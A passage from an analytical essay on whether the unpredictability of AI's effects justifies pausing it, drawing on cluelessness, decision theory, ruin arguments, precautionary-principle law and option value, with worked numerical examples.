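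Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, agrees with Cowen about nearly every technology besides AI, and even about the AI of 2023. But he thinks people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting its details. An observer of the first humans to use fire could have guessed that they would dominate other animals. Mowshowitz expects machines that are smarter and faster than people, and that can copy themselves, to take control in much the same way. His prediction is close to the easy call that Yudkowsky and Soares make.

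He also uses agnosticism to argue against Cowen. Very few of the possible arrangements of matter contain anything that people value, so he argues that someone with no idea what AI will do should expect it to destroy what they care about. This argument also counts scenarios, though with the opposite result, and it fails for the same reason, since nobody is picking an arrangement of matter at random. He has a better answer to the point about the plane, which is that if everyone had to fly eventually, he would first work on making the plane safer.

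In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner points out that a year earlier Cowen had also thought it impossible to predict whether AGI would come soon, and that AI then advanced about as fast as some people in the field had predicted. Many of those people were building the systems and now worried about controlling them. Their accuracy is good evidence that people can forecast AI's capabilities, but weaker evidence that they can forecast its effects on society, where Kokotajlo's predictions went wrong even though his technical ones held up.

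Aschenbrenner, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 percent over twenty years, opposed both a shutdown and unrestricted development. He agreed with Cowen that America must stay ahead of China, and doubted that a six-month pause would achieve much. He proposed a huge research effort on controlling AI and independent tests of powerful models before release. Cowen's point that nobody can stand still does not count against these measures.

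### Holding back is uncertain too

These replies do not refute Cowen's point that a pause would also have unpredictable effects. Researchers might use the time to make AI safer, or reckless developers might use it to catch up. People would go on dying of diseases that AI might have helped to cure, and the next pandemic might arrive before the tools to stop it. So a defender of restraint must show that going ahead is more uncertain than holding back, or worse in some other way.

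It is often plausible that a short delay would have more predictable effects than going ahead. If companies released no new AI systems for six months, most people would work, study and make friends much as they do now. The difference in predictability shrinks as the delay gets longer. Nobody can say much about what 2060 would be like with advanced AI, but the world after a decades-long ban would also be hard to predict, just as nobody in 1990 could have said much about 2025.

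Cowen's claim that a pause is impossible is a separate issue. If China would continue regardless, a pause in America alone might achieve little, however dangerous AI was. But whether a pause is possible depends on what governments can agree on and enforce, and radical agnosticism doesn't help us decide that.

### Whether unforeseen goods and harms cancel

The symmetry objection to the argument from unpredictability is that uncertainty may make no difference, since holding back and going ahead are both uncertain. AI's unforeseen benefits may be as likely and as large as its unforeseen harms. If so, they cancel out, and people should decide based on the effects they can foresee.

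The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed a practical version of it for debates about nanotechnology. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, examines arguments that go straight from "this could happen" to "so we should not do it". He does not think they are always bad. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and puts it to his head for fun, it is sensible to warn him that it could be loaded, even with no reason to think so. But anyone can invent such arguments without limit, since almost any action could conceivably lead to a war. Hansson therefore suggests two tests:

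- Alternative effects. Could the same action just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters as much? Tiny devices that carry drugs around the body might turn out to be toxic after years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.
- Alternative causes. Could the same harm just as plausibly come about without the action? Nanotechnology might widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might any other useful technology that received the money instead.

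The pistol example passes both tests, because pulling the trigger has no comparable benefit and the visitor is in no comparable danger if he puts the pistol down. The argument that AI might do great harm in some way nobody has imagined fails both, because AI might also do great good in some unimagined way, and a world without advanced AI might suffer unimagined harms.

Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, includes a check on how serious a possibility is, based on whether it is new, whether it is limited in space and time, and whether it interferes with complex systems. Advanced AI arguably does badly on all three, because it is new, companies can release it worldwide at once, and it affects labour markets, schools and friendships. People can know this without forecasting what AI will do, so it is a better basis for caution than ignorance alone.

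### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. In a 2000 paper, James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Almost any action can affect who is born later, and those people's lives will usually matter far more than anything the person acting could foresee. Lenman was attacking consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends on its consequences. He argued that we cannot use consequences to decide what to do if we have no idea what most of them are.

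Greaves thinks that in many cases, the unforeseen effects of an action give no reason for or against it. Her example is someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the road. The unforeseen effects of helping cancel in expectation, meaning when each possibility is weighted by its probability, because for any story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. The actual effects will not cancel, and they can pile up in the way random steps do. Someone who takes 10,000 steps, each left or right at random, ends up about 80 steps from the start on average.

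Complex cluelessness is more troubling. It arises when there are reasons to think one option's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better, other reasons to think the alternative's would, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of large government decisions, such as whether to go to war. The reasons on each side are of different kinds, so symmetry doesn't justify treating the options as equal. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

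A pause in AI development looks like a complex case, and Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about how altruists should handle uncertainty, has used it as an illustration. A pause could give safety research and governments time to catch up. It could also come too early for the research to apply to the dangerous systems, or let computing power build up and cause a sudden leap afterwards. Careful developers might obey it while others ignored it. Even after long thought, someone might be unable to say either that one side is stronger or that the two are equal.

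One way to represent this state of mind is with a range. Suppose that a person can say only that the chance of a pause doing good is between 40 and 65 percent, and that the possible good and harm are the same size. If success counts as +1 and failure as −1, the expected value of the pause is:

at 40 percent: 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20

at 65 percent: 0.65 − 0.35 = +0.30

Greaves discusses a permissive rule under which an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better at every point in the range. Pausing and going ahead would then both be acceptable, and the uncertainty would favour neither.

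DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, also challenges the assumption that unknown effects cancel out. When people discover an effect they had overlooked, they should revise their views about what else they may have missed, and they have no reason to expect the remaining goods and harms to balance. The finding that people became less lonely after giving up ChatGPT may be one such discovery. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for all of an action's consequences gives no reason to prefer any action to any other, and that people must rely on other values, such as honesty and compassion. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* recommends using one's best judgement instead of suspending it.

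Cowen himself once argued that foreseeable consequences can still guide a choice whose long-run effects are unknown. In *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), he discussed another of Lenman's examples, in which the Allies must choose between two beaches for D-Day. They have no military reason to prefer either, but landing on one will break a dog's leg. Lenman doubts that the dog should matter much when the fate of the world depends on the choice. Cowen replied that a large enough immediate difference, such as the lives of a hundred civilians, clearly should decide it.

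Cowen also changed the example so that the generals know one thing about the war itself, namely that beach A would be better in the unlikely event of a windstorm. They should then choose A. Even slight knowledge about a major consequence can settle a choice that total ignorance would leave open, and Cowen thought people nearly always have some such knowledge. This fits badly with his later advice on AI, because if slight knowledge can settle a choice, the arguments about extinction are worth examining in detail, even if each scenario is unlikely.

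### What a wide spread costs

Even if good and bad surprises are equally likely and equally large, they may not matter equally. An extra $10,000 a year matters much more to a poor family than to a millionaire. For the same reason, losing half its income would hurt a society more than gaining the same amount would help it.

Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, under which doubling someone's income does as much good as halving it does harm. Suppose that a society can have a living standard of 100 for certain, or take a gamble with an even chance of 150 or 50. The average is 100 either way. With logarithmic utility, the gamble is only as good as a certain living standard of:

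√(150 × 50) = √7,500 ≈ 86.6

The spread therefore costs the society about 13 percent. To make up for it, a gamble with the same proportional spread must have a higher average:

100 ÷ 0.866 ≈ 115.5

So the society should accept such a gamble only if it expects to be at least about 15.5 percent better off on average. The size of this hurdle depends heavily on the spread, and a large enough benefit can clear it:

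| Even chance of | Average | Equivalent certain living standard |
|---|---|---|
| 110 or 90 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 150 or 50 | 100 | 86.6 |
| 173 or 58 | 115.5 | 100 |
| 300 or 50 | 175 | 122.5 |

The outcomes are furthest apart in the last row, and the gamble is still well worth taking. The wage range in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, from 9 percent lower to 30 percent higher, gives a more realistic case. An even chance of 91 or 130 would be worth about 109. This figure leaves out how unequally the gains and losses would be distributed, which could make the result much worse for many workers.

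The hurdle is lower if holding back is also uncertain, which is Cowen's point about the status quo. If holding back means an even chance of 120 or 80 instead of a certain 100, it is worth only about 98, and the hurdle falls from 15.5 percent to about 13 percent. If holding back is as uncertain as going ahead, the hurdle disappears.

The calculation also requires odds, which people lack under Knightian uncertainty. The gamble between 150 and 50 beats a certain 100 only if the chance of the good outcome is above about 63 percent. Someone who can say only that this chance is between 40 and 80 percent cannot use the formula to choose. A rule such as maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, requires no odds, but it needs its own justification.

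### When one of the outcomes is ruin

Even a quite unlikely danger can outweigh a large expected benefit if it is severe enough. Suppose that the gamble between 300 and 50 also carries a 1 percent chance of leaving society with a living standard of 1. The gamble's value falls from 122.5 to about 117, so it is still worth taking. If the chance of this near-total collapse exceeds about 4 percent, the gamble is no longer worth taking.

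The formula breaks down if the worst outcome is zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of total ruin would outweigh any benefit. People don't live this way, since they risk death whenever they cross a road. The economist Charles Jones avoided the problem in a 2024 paper by treating extinction as a very large but finite loss. In one version of his model, AI makes people 10 percent richer every year, carries a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, and can be switched off at any time. With logarithmic utility, society should run it for 40 years and accept a total risk of about one in three, because the survivors would be about 55 times richer. If the value of extra income falls somewhat faster as people get richer, society should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4 percent. Economists disagree about how fast it falls, and in this model that determines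 whether society should run AI for decades or only a few years.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, known for his books on rare events, and four co-authors argued in 2014 that ruin should not enter such sums at all. Losses from ordinary harms can balance against gains elsewhere, but a gambler who goes bankrupt can't play the next round. A society that keeps taking a small risk of ruin will almost certainly meet it in the end. If the risk is *p* each year, the chance of ruin within *n* years is:

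1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A 1 percent annual risk of ruin becomes a risk of about 63 percent over a century. Taleb and his co-authors argue that when ruin is possible, doubts about a scientific model are a reason for more caution, because the model may have missed how ruin could happen. This is the best answer to the objection that unforeseen effects could be good as well as bad, since no unforeseen benefit can compensate people who no longer exist.

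Unpredictability alone does not justify restraint. Taleb and his co-authors apply their argument for precaution only to harms that can spread through a whole system and cannot be reversed. They thought that genetically modified crops met this condition and that nuclear power stations, whose accidents stay fairly local, mostly did not. A defender of restraint therefore has to explain how AI could cause such harm, and the most likely candidates, such as loss of control or an engineered pandemic, are specific harms. Mass unemployment or lonelier teenagers would be very bad, but most societies could survive them.

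The formula also assumes that the risk never falls. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year as people learn to manage the technology, the total never reaches 2 percent. Holding back may also risk ruin. If advanced AI added one percentage point to the risk of human extinction but removed two by preventing pandemics, a person who cared only about avoiding ruin would want to build it.

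### The reversal test

People may also exaggerate the dangers of change simply because they are used to things as they are. In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect this, while discussing whether to raise human intelligence by medical means. Someone who thinks raising intelligence would be bad is asked whether lowering it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level is best. Without an explanation, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias.

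The test is awkward for anyone who thinks AI is advancing at the right speed, because today's speed results from investment, competition and the supply of chips. Nobody chose it as the best speed for society. People who want to slow down pass more easily because they think the present speed is wrong, but they still have to say at what point slowing further would stop being an improvement.

The reversal test is harder to pass for someone who wants to freeze AI at its present level because the effects of better systems are unpredictable. Most such people would presumably not want to delete the AI that already exists, so they need to explain why today's level is the right one. They can say that people have adapted to today's systems and begun to learn what they do, while any large change is disruptive and risky. Bostrom and Ord accept that such answers can be legitimate. But people would also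 adapt to a slightly better system, and could then give the same reason for staying at the new level. The explanation therefore supports taking smaller steps, with time to adjust between them, rather than setting a permanent ceiling.

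## Precautionary principles and harms nobody can name

Defenders of restraint can look for an established rule in environmental and health law, where governments often have to act before scientists agree. That rule, the precautionary principle, has more than twenty definitions (Kaivanto, 2025, *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*). Most have three parts: a threat of harm, a level of evidence that the threat is real, and a response. For example, a city might decide that if biologists have good reason to suspect a pesticide of killing bees, shops must stop selling it until someone has studied it further.

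Such a rule is hard to write for a harm that nobody can name. If the threat is only "something bad", it is unclear what would count as evidence for it or whether withdrawing the pesticide from sale would prevent it.

### Three legal versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

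Kaivanto treats this as the standard weak version of the principle. It removes one excuse for inaction, but a government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much. The wording sets no minimum level of evidence, so a very broad reading might cover a threat that nobody can describe. But officials can't judge whether a measure is cost-effective without knowing what it is supposed to prevent.

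The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, was more explicit about evidence. Its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) requires officials to identify the potentially harmful effects of a product or process first. Scientists must then evaluate the danger as fully as they can. The principle applies only if their evidence is too limited or inconclusive to determine the risk.

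Even then, any measure must be proportionate and consistent with how the authorities treat similar cases. Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. A ban is sometimes the only adequate response, but the Commission thought that funding research or warning the public could be enough in other cases. A measure can stay in force as long as the science remains inconclusive and the danger seems too great to accept, provided that research continues.

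In 2002 an EU court applied similar conditions in a case about animal feed. Farmers had long added low doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's member governments, banned four of these antibiotics. It feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, so that important medicines would stop working. Pfizer Animal Health, the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, asked the court to annul the ban. The EU's own scientific committee had found too little evidence of a risk and not recommended withdrawing the drug.

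The court ruled that a preventive measure may not rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (quoted in Segnana, *The Precautionary Principle*, 2002). According to the court's press release, there must be some probability that the harm a measure is specifically designed to prevent will occur (reproduced in Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002).

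The court nevertheless upheld the ban. The Council could point to several studies, including one on live rats, and it had examined the committee's reasoning before departing from it. The court also considered antibiotic resistance virtually irreversible. It held that scientists should advise on a danger and politicians should decide how much of it a society will accept. In a parallel case, it upheld the ban on another of the antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, although the committee had given no opinion on that drug, because it considered research on related antibiotics sufficient.

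EU authorities can therefore take substantial precautions on incomplete evidence, as long as they can say what harm they fear and how it might come about. Leonelli's *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* criticises the EU courts' later reliance on quantitative thresholds. A court without such thresholds might accept weaker evidence, but it would still need to know what harm the evidence concerned.

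| | Threat | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not postpone cost-effective measures |
| European Commission | An identified danger to the environment or to human, animal or plant health | A scientific evaluation that leaves the danger uncertain | Proportionate measures, open to review |
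| Pfizer judgment | The harm that a measure is specifically designed to prevent | Scientific support beyond mere conjecture | Measures up to a ban |
| Argument from unpredictability | Any bad effect, including those nobody has thought of | The lack of reliable forecasts | Slow or pause development |

The legal versions of the precautionary principle let officials act despite gaps in their knowledge, but only once they have some sign of danger. None of them supports the argument from unpredictability, in which the gaps themselves count as that sign.

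Parts of the argument could be rewritten to fit the precautionary principle. People can name mass unemployment and emotional dependence on chatbots as possible harms, and economists and psychologists have some idea of how each might come about. If legislators extended the principle beyond health and the environment, these harms might qualify. But a defender who relies on them is now arguing from specific harms, so the response has to suit them. More generous unemployment insurance, or a rule against designing chatbots to make users dependent, might be more proportionate than a pause.

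### Jonas on power and foresight

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, came closer to arguing from unpredictability itself. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), he argued that technology had changed the scale of human action. For most of history, people's actions mainly affected those nearby, and nobody blamed them for consequences centuries later. The effects of modern technology spread across the world, last far into the future and build on one another. Jonas concluded that people now have a duty to know what their actions will do, and that ignorance is no longer an excuse. But they can't fully meet this duty, because "predictive knowledge falls behind the technical knowledge" that gives them their power. He therefore thought they must recognise their ignorance and restrain themselves.

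In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, Jonas argued that when forecasts about such large matters conflict, people should give priority to the bad one. He reasoned that evolution's small steps leave room for many mistakes, while large technological projects take big steps and leave little time to correct them. A technology also gathers momentum, so people have more freedom at the start than they will have later. Jonas also thought humanity was too precious an inheritance to gamble with. In his view, people may sometimes risk their own interests or even those of others, but nobody may risk the whole of humanity merely to improve on what it already has. He made an exception for a desperate gamble to escape an even greater evil.

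Hans Jonas's argument resembles the ruin argument, but he wanted to protect more than survival. He wanted people to act in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life" (Bertrand Guillaume, *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, 2019). Humanity could survive and still lose something essential, such as the capacity to take responsibility. Jonas's concern therefore extends to some of the psychological effects of AI.

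Jonas doesn't justify restraint by ignorance alone, because people can give priority to a forecast of harm only if somebody has made one. He thought that an ethics of the future begins with a duty to imagine the distant effects of technology, and he recommended a "heuristics of fear", in which people discover what they value by picturing its loss. On this view, someone who feels uneasy about AI but can't say what might go wrong would need to think harder before calling for restraint.

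Cowen expects AI to help with other threats to humanity. If he is right, Jonas's exception for desperate gambles may also allow people to build it. Each side would then be forecasting harm, one from building AI and the other from not building it, and Jonas's rule does not settle which forecast people should heed.

Forecasts of doom also have a poor record. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. In 1970 the head of the Smithsonian Institution predicted that 75 percent of animal species would be extinct before 2000.

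Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists after a disaster fails to arrive. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his reason: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". This is a reasonable defence of Russell, who campaigned against nuclear weapons and may have helped to make war less likely. It doesn't work well for the prediction about animals, since most species survived without any rescue effort on that scale. It also makes warnings impossible to refute, because their defenders can claim to have been right if the disaster comes and credit the warning if it doesn't.

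### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a precautionary principle based on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He imagined someone choosing between two options. With the first, she will either receive $100 or be shot, and with the second, she will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If she has no idea of the odds, it seems sensible to choose the second.

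Maximin would also forbid many ordinary risks, so Gardiner limited it to cases that meet three conditions, which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Gardiner added that the outcomes must be realistic. He thought climate change met all these requirements, because the damage could be catastrophic and the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions.

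The possible outcomes of advanced AI may well lack reliable probabilities, and some of them would be unacceptable. But most people care a great deal about curing diseases and escaping poverty, so the condition that people care little about the gains they give up is much harder to meet. A delay of a few months comes closer to meeting it than a ban of several decades, because it gives up far less, although some patients might die during the delay.

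Maximin also needs a list of outcomes. Suppose that officials score possible futures by living standards, with 100 for today's level:

| Possibility | Go ahead with AI | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes most people richer | 150 | 100 |
| AI causes lasting mass unemployment | 60 | 100 |
| A pandemic strikes that advanced AI could have contained | 90 | 40 |
| Something nobody has thought of | ? | ? |

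If officials consider only the effects on wealth and jobs, the worst score is 60 for going ahead and 100 for holding back, so maximin favours holding back. If someone then thinks of the pandemic, the worst score for holding back falls to 40, and maximin favours going ahead. That result is final under Knightian uncertainty, because the list of outcomes is complete, but under ignorance the bottom row remains, and for either option it could contain something worse than any outcome on the list.

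Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic effectively excludes outcomes nobody has imagined, because nobody can judge whether they are realistic. This makes his principle usable, but it also means a harm nobody can name can't trigger it.

### Sunstein on Knightian uncertainty and AI

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard legal scholar and longstanding critic of precautionary principles, partly agreed with Gardiner in a 2025 article that uses AI as one of its examples. He first defended the idea that people sometimes have no probabilities to work with. The economist Milton Friedman had rejected this idea, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. Sunstein replied that one could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that this wouldn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty.

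In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) sides with Friedman. Policymakers have to choose something, even if it is to do nothing, and every choice is implicitly a bet. Phillips-Robins would rather they estimate the odds openly and improve the estimates over time. That is good advice when evidence is accumulating, but it is less helpful when people must decide before they have any, since a number can make a guess look better founded than it is.

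Sunstein suggests that officials who lack probabilities should still ask how much worse one option's worst case is than another's, and what they would give up to avoid it. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a new technology would bring a society $2 billion a year at best and cost it $10 million a year at worst. Under maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, the society would ban the technology, but if it could easily absorb the loss, it might sensibly allow the technology anyway. Maximin makes much more sense when the worst case is a catastrophe and society would give up little to avoid it.

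In cases between these, what society gives up by being cautious matters a great deal. Sunstein points out that a society facing many possible catastrophes could spend so much on eliminating one that it had nothing left for very bad events that were almost certain to happen. He also warns that eliminating AI's worst-case scenarios would mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. But he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

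Sunstein's method gives some support to restraint under Knightian uncertainty, but not under ignorance, which he sets aside. It would not work under ignorance because officials can't compare the size of losses that nobody has imagined.

### Rules that forbid every option

Sunstein's best-known objection is that stronger versions of the principle, if followed consistently, forbid every option, including inaction. A rule against any action that might cause serious harm forbids building AI, which might cause a disaster. It also forbids holding AI back, because a world without advanced AI might fail to prevent some other disaster. Phillips-Robins gives the similar example of research on new pathogens, which might help stop the next pandemic or might cause it.

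Defenders of precaution reply that this objection refutes only a crude rule. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in a 2015 book on the principle, requires any precaution to be proportional, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Among consistent precautions, the efficient one is the one that achieves the goal with the fewest bad side effects.

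Steel illustrates this with climate change. Suppose the rule is to restrict any activity that could lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Greenhouse gas emissions meet that condition. A carbon tax might slow economic growth, but scientists know of no plausible way it would cause a catastrophe. The rule therefore recommends the tax and does not forbid it.

The same rule could support some restraint on AI. Terrorists who use a model to design a virus could plausibly cause a catastrophe, while there is no obvious way a six-month delay would cause one. A fifty-year ban might cause one, if it left people defenceless against a pandemic that better AI could have stopped.

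Steel's test rules out restraint based only on unnamed harms. A rule to restrict anything that could have terrible effects nobody has thought of applies to delaying AI as much as to AI itself, so it both recommends the delay and forbids it. Hansson's test of alternative effects leads to much the same result. Efficiency can't be used to choose between precautions either, because nobody can compare how well two precautions protect people from an unknown harm.

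Phillips-Robins doubts that a test of plausibility can work without numbers. A one-in-10,000 chance of an accident might be acceptable at a nuclear power station, while even a one-in-100,000 chance of leaking a new pathogen might be too high. A regulator therefore needs probabilities to set the threshold, and might as well use them to weigh all the costs and benefits. This objection is strong where rough probabilities exist, but scientists can often describe how a harm would happen before they can say how often it would. In 1998, for example, they could explain how antibiotic resistance might pass from livestock to people, although nobody had measured how much of it did.

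There is also a more technical dispute about whether precaution is coherent. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson proved that some precise versions of the principle conflict with other plausible rules of choice. Under one version, people should reject whichever option is more likely to end in catastrophe, and treat two options as equally good if catastrophe is equally likely under both. Suppose two medicines each carry a one-in-a-million risk of death, but one gives headaches to nine patients in ten and the other to one in ten. By this rule, the medicines are equally good, although anyone would prefer fewer headaches.

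Another philosopher, Thomas Boyer-Kassem, objected that Peterson had assumed people can compare all the relevant probabilities and values, which they often can't do in the cases that matter most. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, gives slowing AI research as an example of a choice under massive uncertainty. Slowing down might help prevent human extinction, or it might delay large improvements in the lives of millions. Stewart then proves that the conflict remains even if people can't make many of the comparisons Peterson assumed.

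The medicines case is not a serious problem for precaution, because a defender can use headaches to break the tie. Stewart acknowledges that defenders might reject the instruction about ties, and also generalises a second theorem that does not depend on that instruction.

A footnote in Stewart's paper matters more for the argument from unpredictability. Boyer-Kassem had claimed that the precautionary principle is especially important when outcomes are poorly defined. Stewart allows outcomes to be vague and open to revision, but doubts that the principle has any interesting application "without some specification of relevant outcomes". People can use a precautionary principle without knowing the odds, but a critic such as Stewart and a defender such as Gardiner agree that they need at least a rough idea of what they are trying to avoid.

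### The innovation principle

Since 2013, European industry groups have promoted an innovation principle to complement the precautionary one. Its weak form requires officials to consider how a proposed rule would affect innovation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, has argued for a much stronger form for AI, in which speculative worries should not hold back concrete benefits. That form is nearly the opposite of the strongest precautionary rules.

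Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of both principles are compatible, because both ask officials to consider two possible mistakes. They might block a technology that would have been safe, or allow one that turns out to be harmful. Kaivanto compares the expected costs of these mistakes:

ratio = expected cost of wrongly blocking ÷ expected cost of wrongly allowing

Officials should block the technology if the ratio is low enough, allow it if the ratio is high enough, and wait and monitor in between. The boundaries depend on how well scientists can tell harmful technologies from safe ones. If they can't tell them apart at all, the middle range disappears, and officials should block the technology whenever the ratio is below 1.

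For example, suppose that a technology has a 90 percent chance of being safe. Wrongly blocking it would cost 10, in some common unit, and wrongly allowing it would cost 200. The ratio is:

(0.90 × 10) ÷ (0.10 × 200) = 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45

Officials should therefore block it. If the loss from wrongly allowing it were only 50, the ratio would rise to 1.8 and they should allow it. Scientists are equally unable to show whether the technology is harmful in both cases, so that inability alone does not favour restraint. The decision depends on the size of the losses, which nobody can estimate for harms and benefits that nobody has named.

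Kaivanto adds that the public is in a similar position when it stops trusting scientists. Each interest group then relies on its own view of the downsides, and society becomes polarised. Kaivanto recommends letting companies test AI under supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale, which limits the damage from a mistake while regulators learn more.

### Who has to prove what

Principle 15 does not specify who must supply the evidence. In January 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin and agreed that the burden of proof should fall on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public. Kaivanto also cites a stricter rule from 2002, under which a risky activity must stop "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur", which, taken literally, requires more certainty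 than a criminal conviction does.

The pause letter asks developers to have justified confidence, though not certainty, that a system's effects will be positive and its risks manageable. Bailey objects that this amounts to requiring "nearly perfect foresight", which people don't have. He prefers trial and error, and cites Sam Altman's plan to release less powerful systems first and learn from them.

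Bailey overstates how hard it is to show that risks are manageable. Engineers can be confident that a bridge will stand without foreseeing everything that will happen on it, and AI developers can test for particular dangers. His argument about positive effects is stronger. To be confident that AI will do more good than harm overall, a developer would have to forecast its effects on wages, friendships and much else, and nobody has shown that they can do this years in advance. Bailey's own proposal also depends on people being able to survive and correct their errors.

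There are good reasons to ask developers for evidence of safety. They know their systems best, can afford the tests and profit from the release, while other people bear much of any harm. EU law already requires companies to show that medicines, pesticides and food additives are safe before selling them. For most other products, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the Commission's policy. Regulators may shift the burden of proof to the producer in particular cases, but not for all products.

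Medicine shows the limits of such a burden. A drug company tests for effects that it and the regulator have specified, such as changes in blood pressure, and records any other reactions among trial participants. Before American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, they considered whether it was safe for the women who would take it. They didn't require the company to predict how the pill would affect marriage, careers or the birth rate, which it probably could never have done.

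An AI developer could accept a similar burden for named harms. Before releasing a model, it could present evidence that the model gives little help to someone trying to build a weapon, or does not encourage delusions. But the developer could not prove that nothing unforeseen will go wrong.

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into the duty to produce evidence and the risk of losing if the evidence is inconclusive. Developers can reasonably bear the duty to produce evidence, which mostly takes time and money. The risk of losing matters far more for unpredictable effects, because the evidence about them will always be inconclusive before release. Whoever assigns that risk therefore decides whether development goes ahead. If developers bear it, they can release nothing, and if the public bears it, developers can release anything that passes the tests for known harms.

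## When it pays to wait and learn

Evidence about AI's effects that is inconclusive before release may be much clearer a few years later. Someone who expects AI to do more good than harm might therefore still prefer to wait. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more.

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to build on a stretch of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. A planner who preserves the land can still build if few people turn out to care about it, whereas building destroys the wilderness for good. Preserving it therefore has an extra value, even for a planner with no particular dislike of risk. A planner who ignores the chance to learn will miss that value. The French economist Claude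 Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how this work relates to a theory of business investment, in which a company may sensibly postpone building a profitable factory until it knows more.

OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three requirements for an option-value argument for waiting: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Unpredictability meets only the first. A defender must also argue that AI's effects would be hard to undo and that people will understand them better after a delay. Option value gives no reason to wait if waiting won't make the effects more predictable.

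### A two-period example

Suppose that a new technology is good with probability 0.6 and bad with probability 0.4. A good technology brings society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and a bad one does harm of 8 in each. For simplicity, the second period counts as much as the first.

If the government allows the technology now and can never withdraw it, the expected value is:

2 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8) = 5.6

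If the government waits one period and learns the truth, it will allow the technology only if it is good:

0.6 × 10 = 6

Waiting is better, even though allowing the technology now has a positive expected value. By waiting, the government gives up an expected 2.8 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 3.2 in the second.

The answer changes if the government can withdraw the technology after seeing how the first period goes. Allowing it now is then worth 2.8 + 6 = 8.8. The answer also changes if the government learns nothing by waiting, because it then faces the same gamble one period later, with only 2.8 left to gain. Delay is therefore justified only if the technology can't be withdrawn once allowed and the government can learn about its effects without deploying it.

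It also depends on how long the effects last. The table compares the original example with one in which the technology lasts for ten periods:

| | Two periods | Ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it now, permanently | 5.6 | 28 |
| Wait one period and learn the truth | 6 | 54 |
| Allow it now, with a chance to withdraw it after one period | 8.8 | 56.8 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | 2.8 | 25.2 |

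Over ten periods, waiting to learn is worth almost twice as much as permanently allowing the technology, because a mistake lasts much longer and the delay takes only a tenth of the time.

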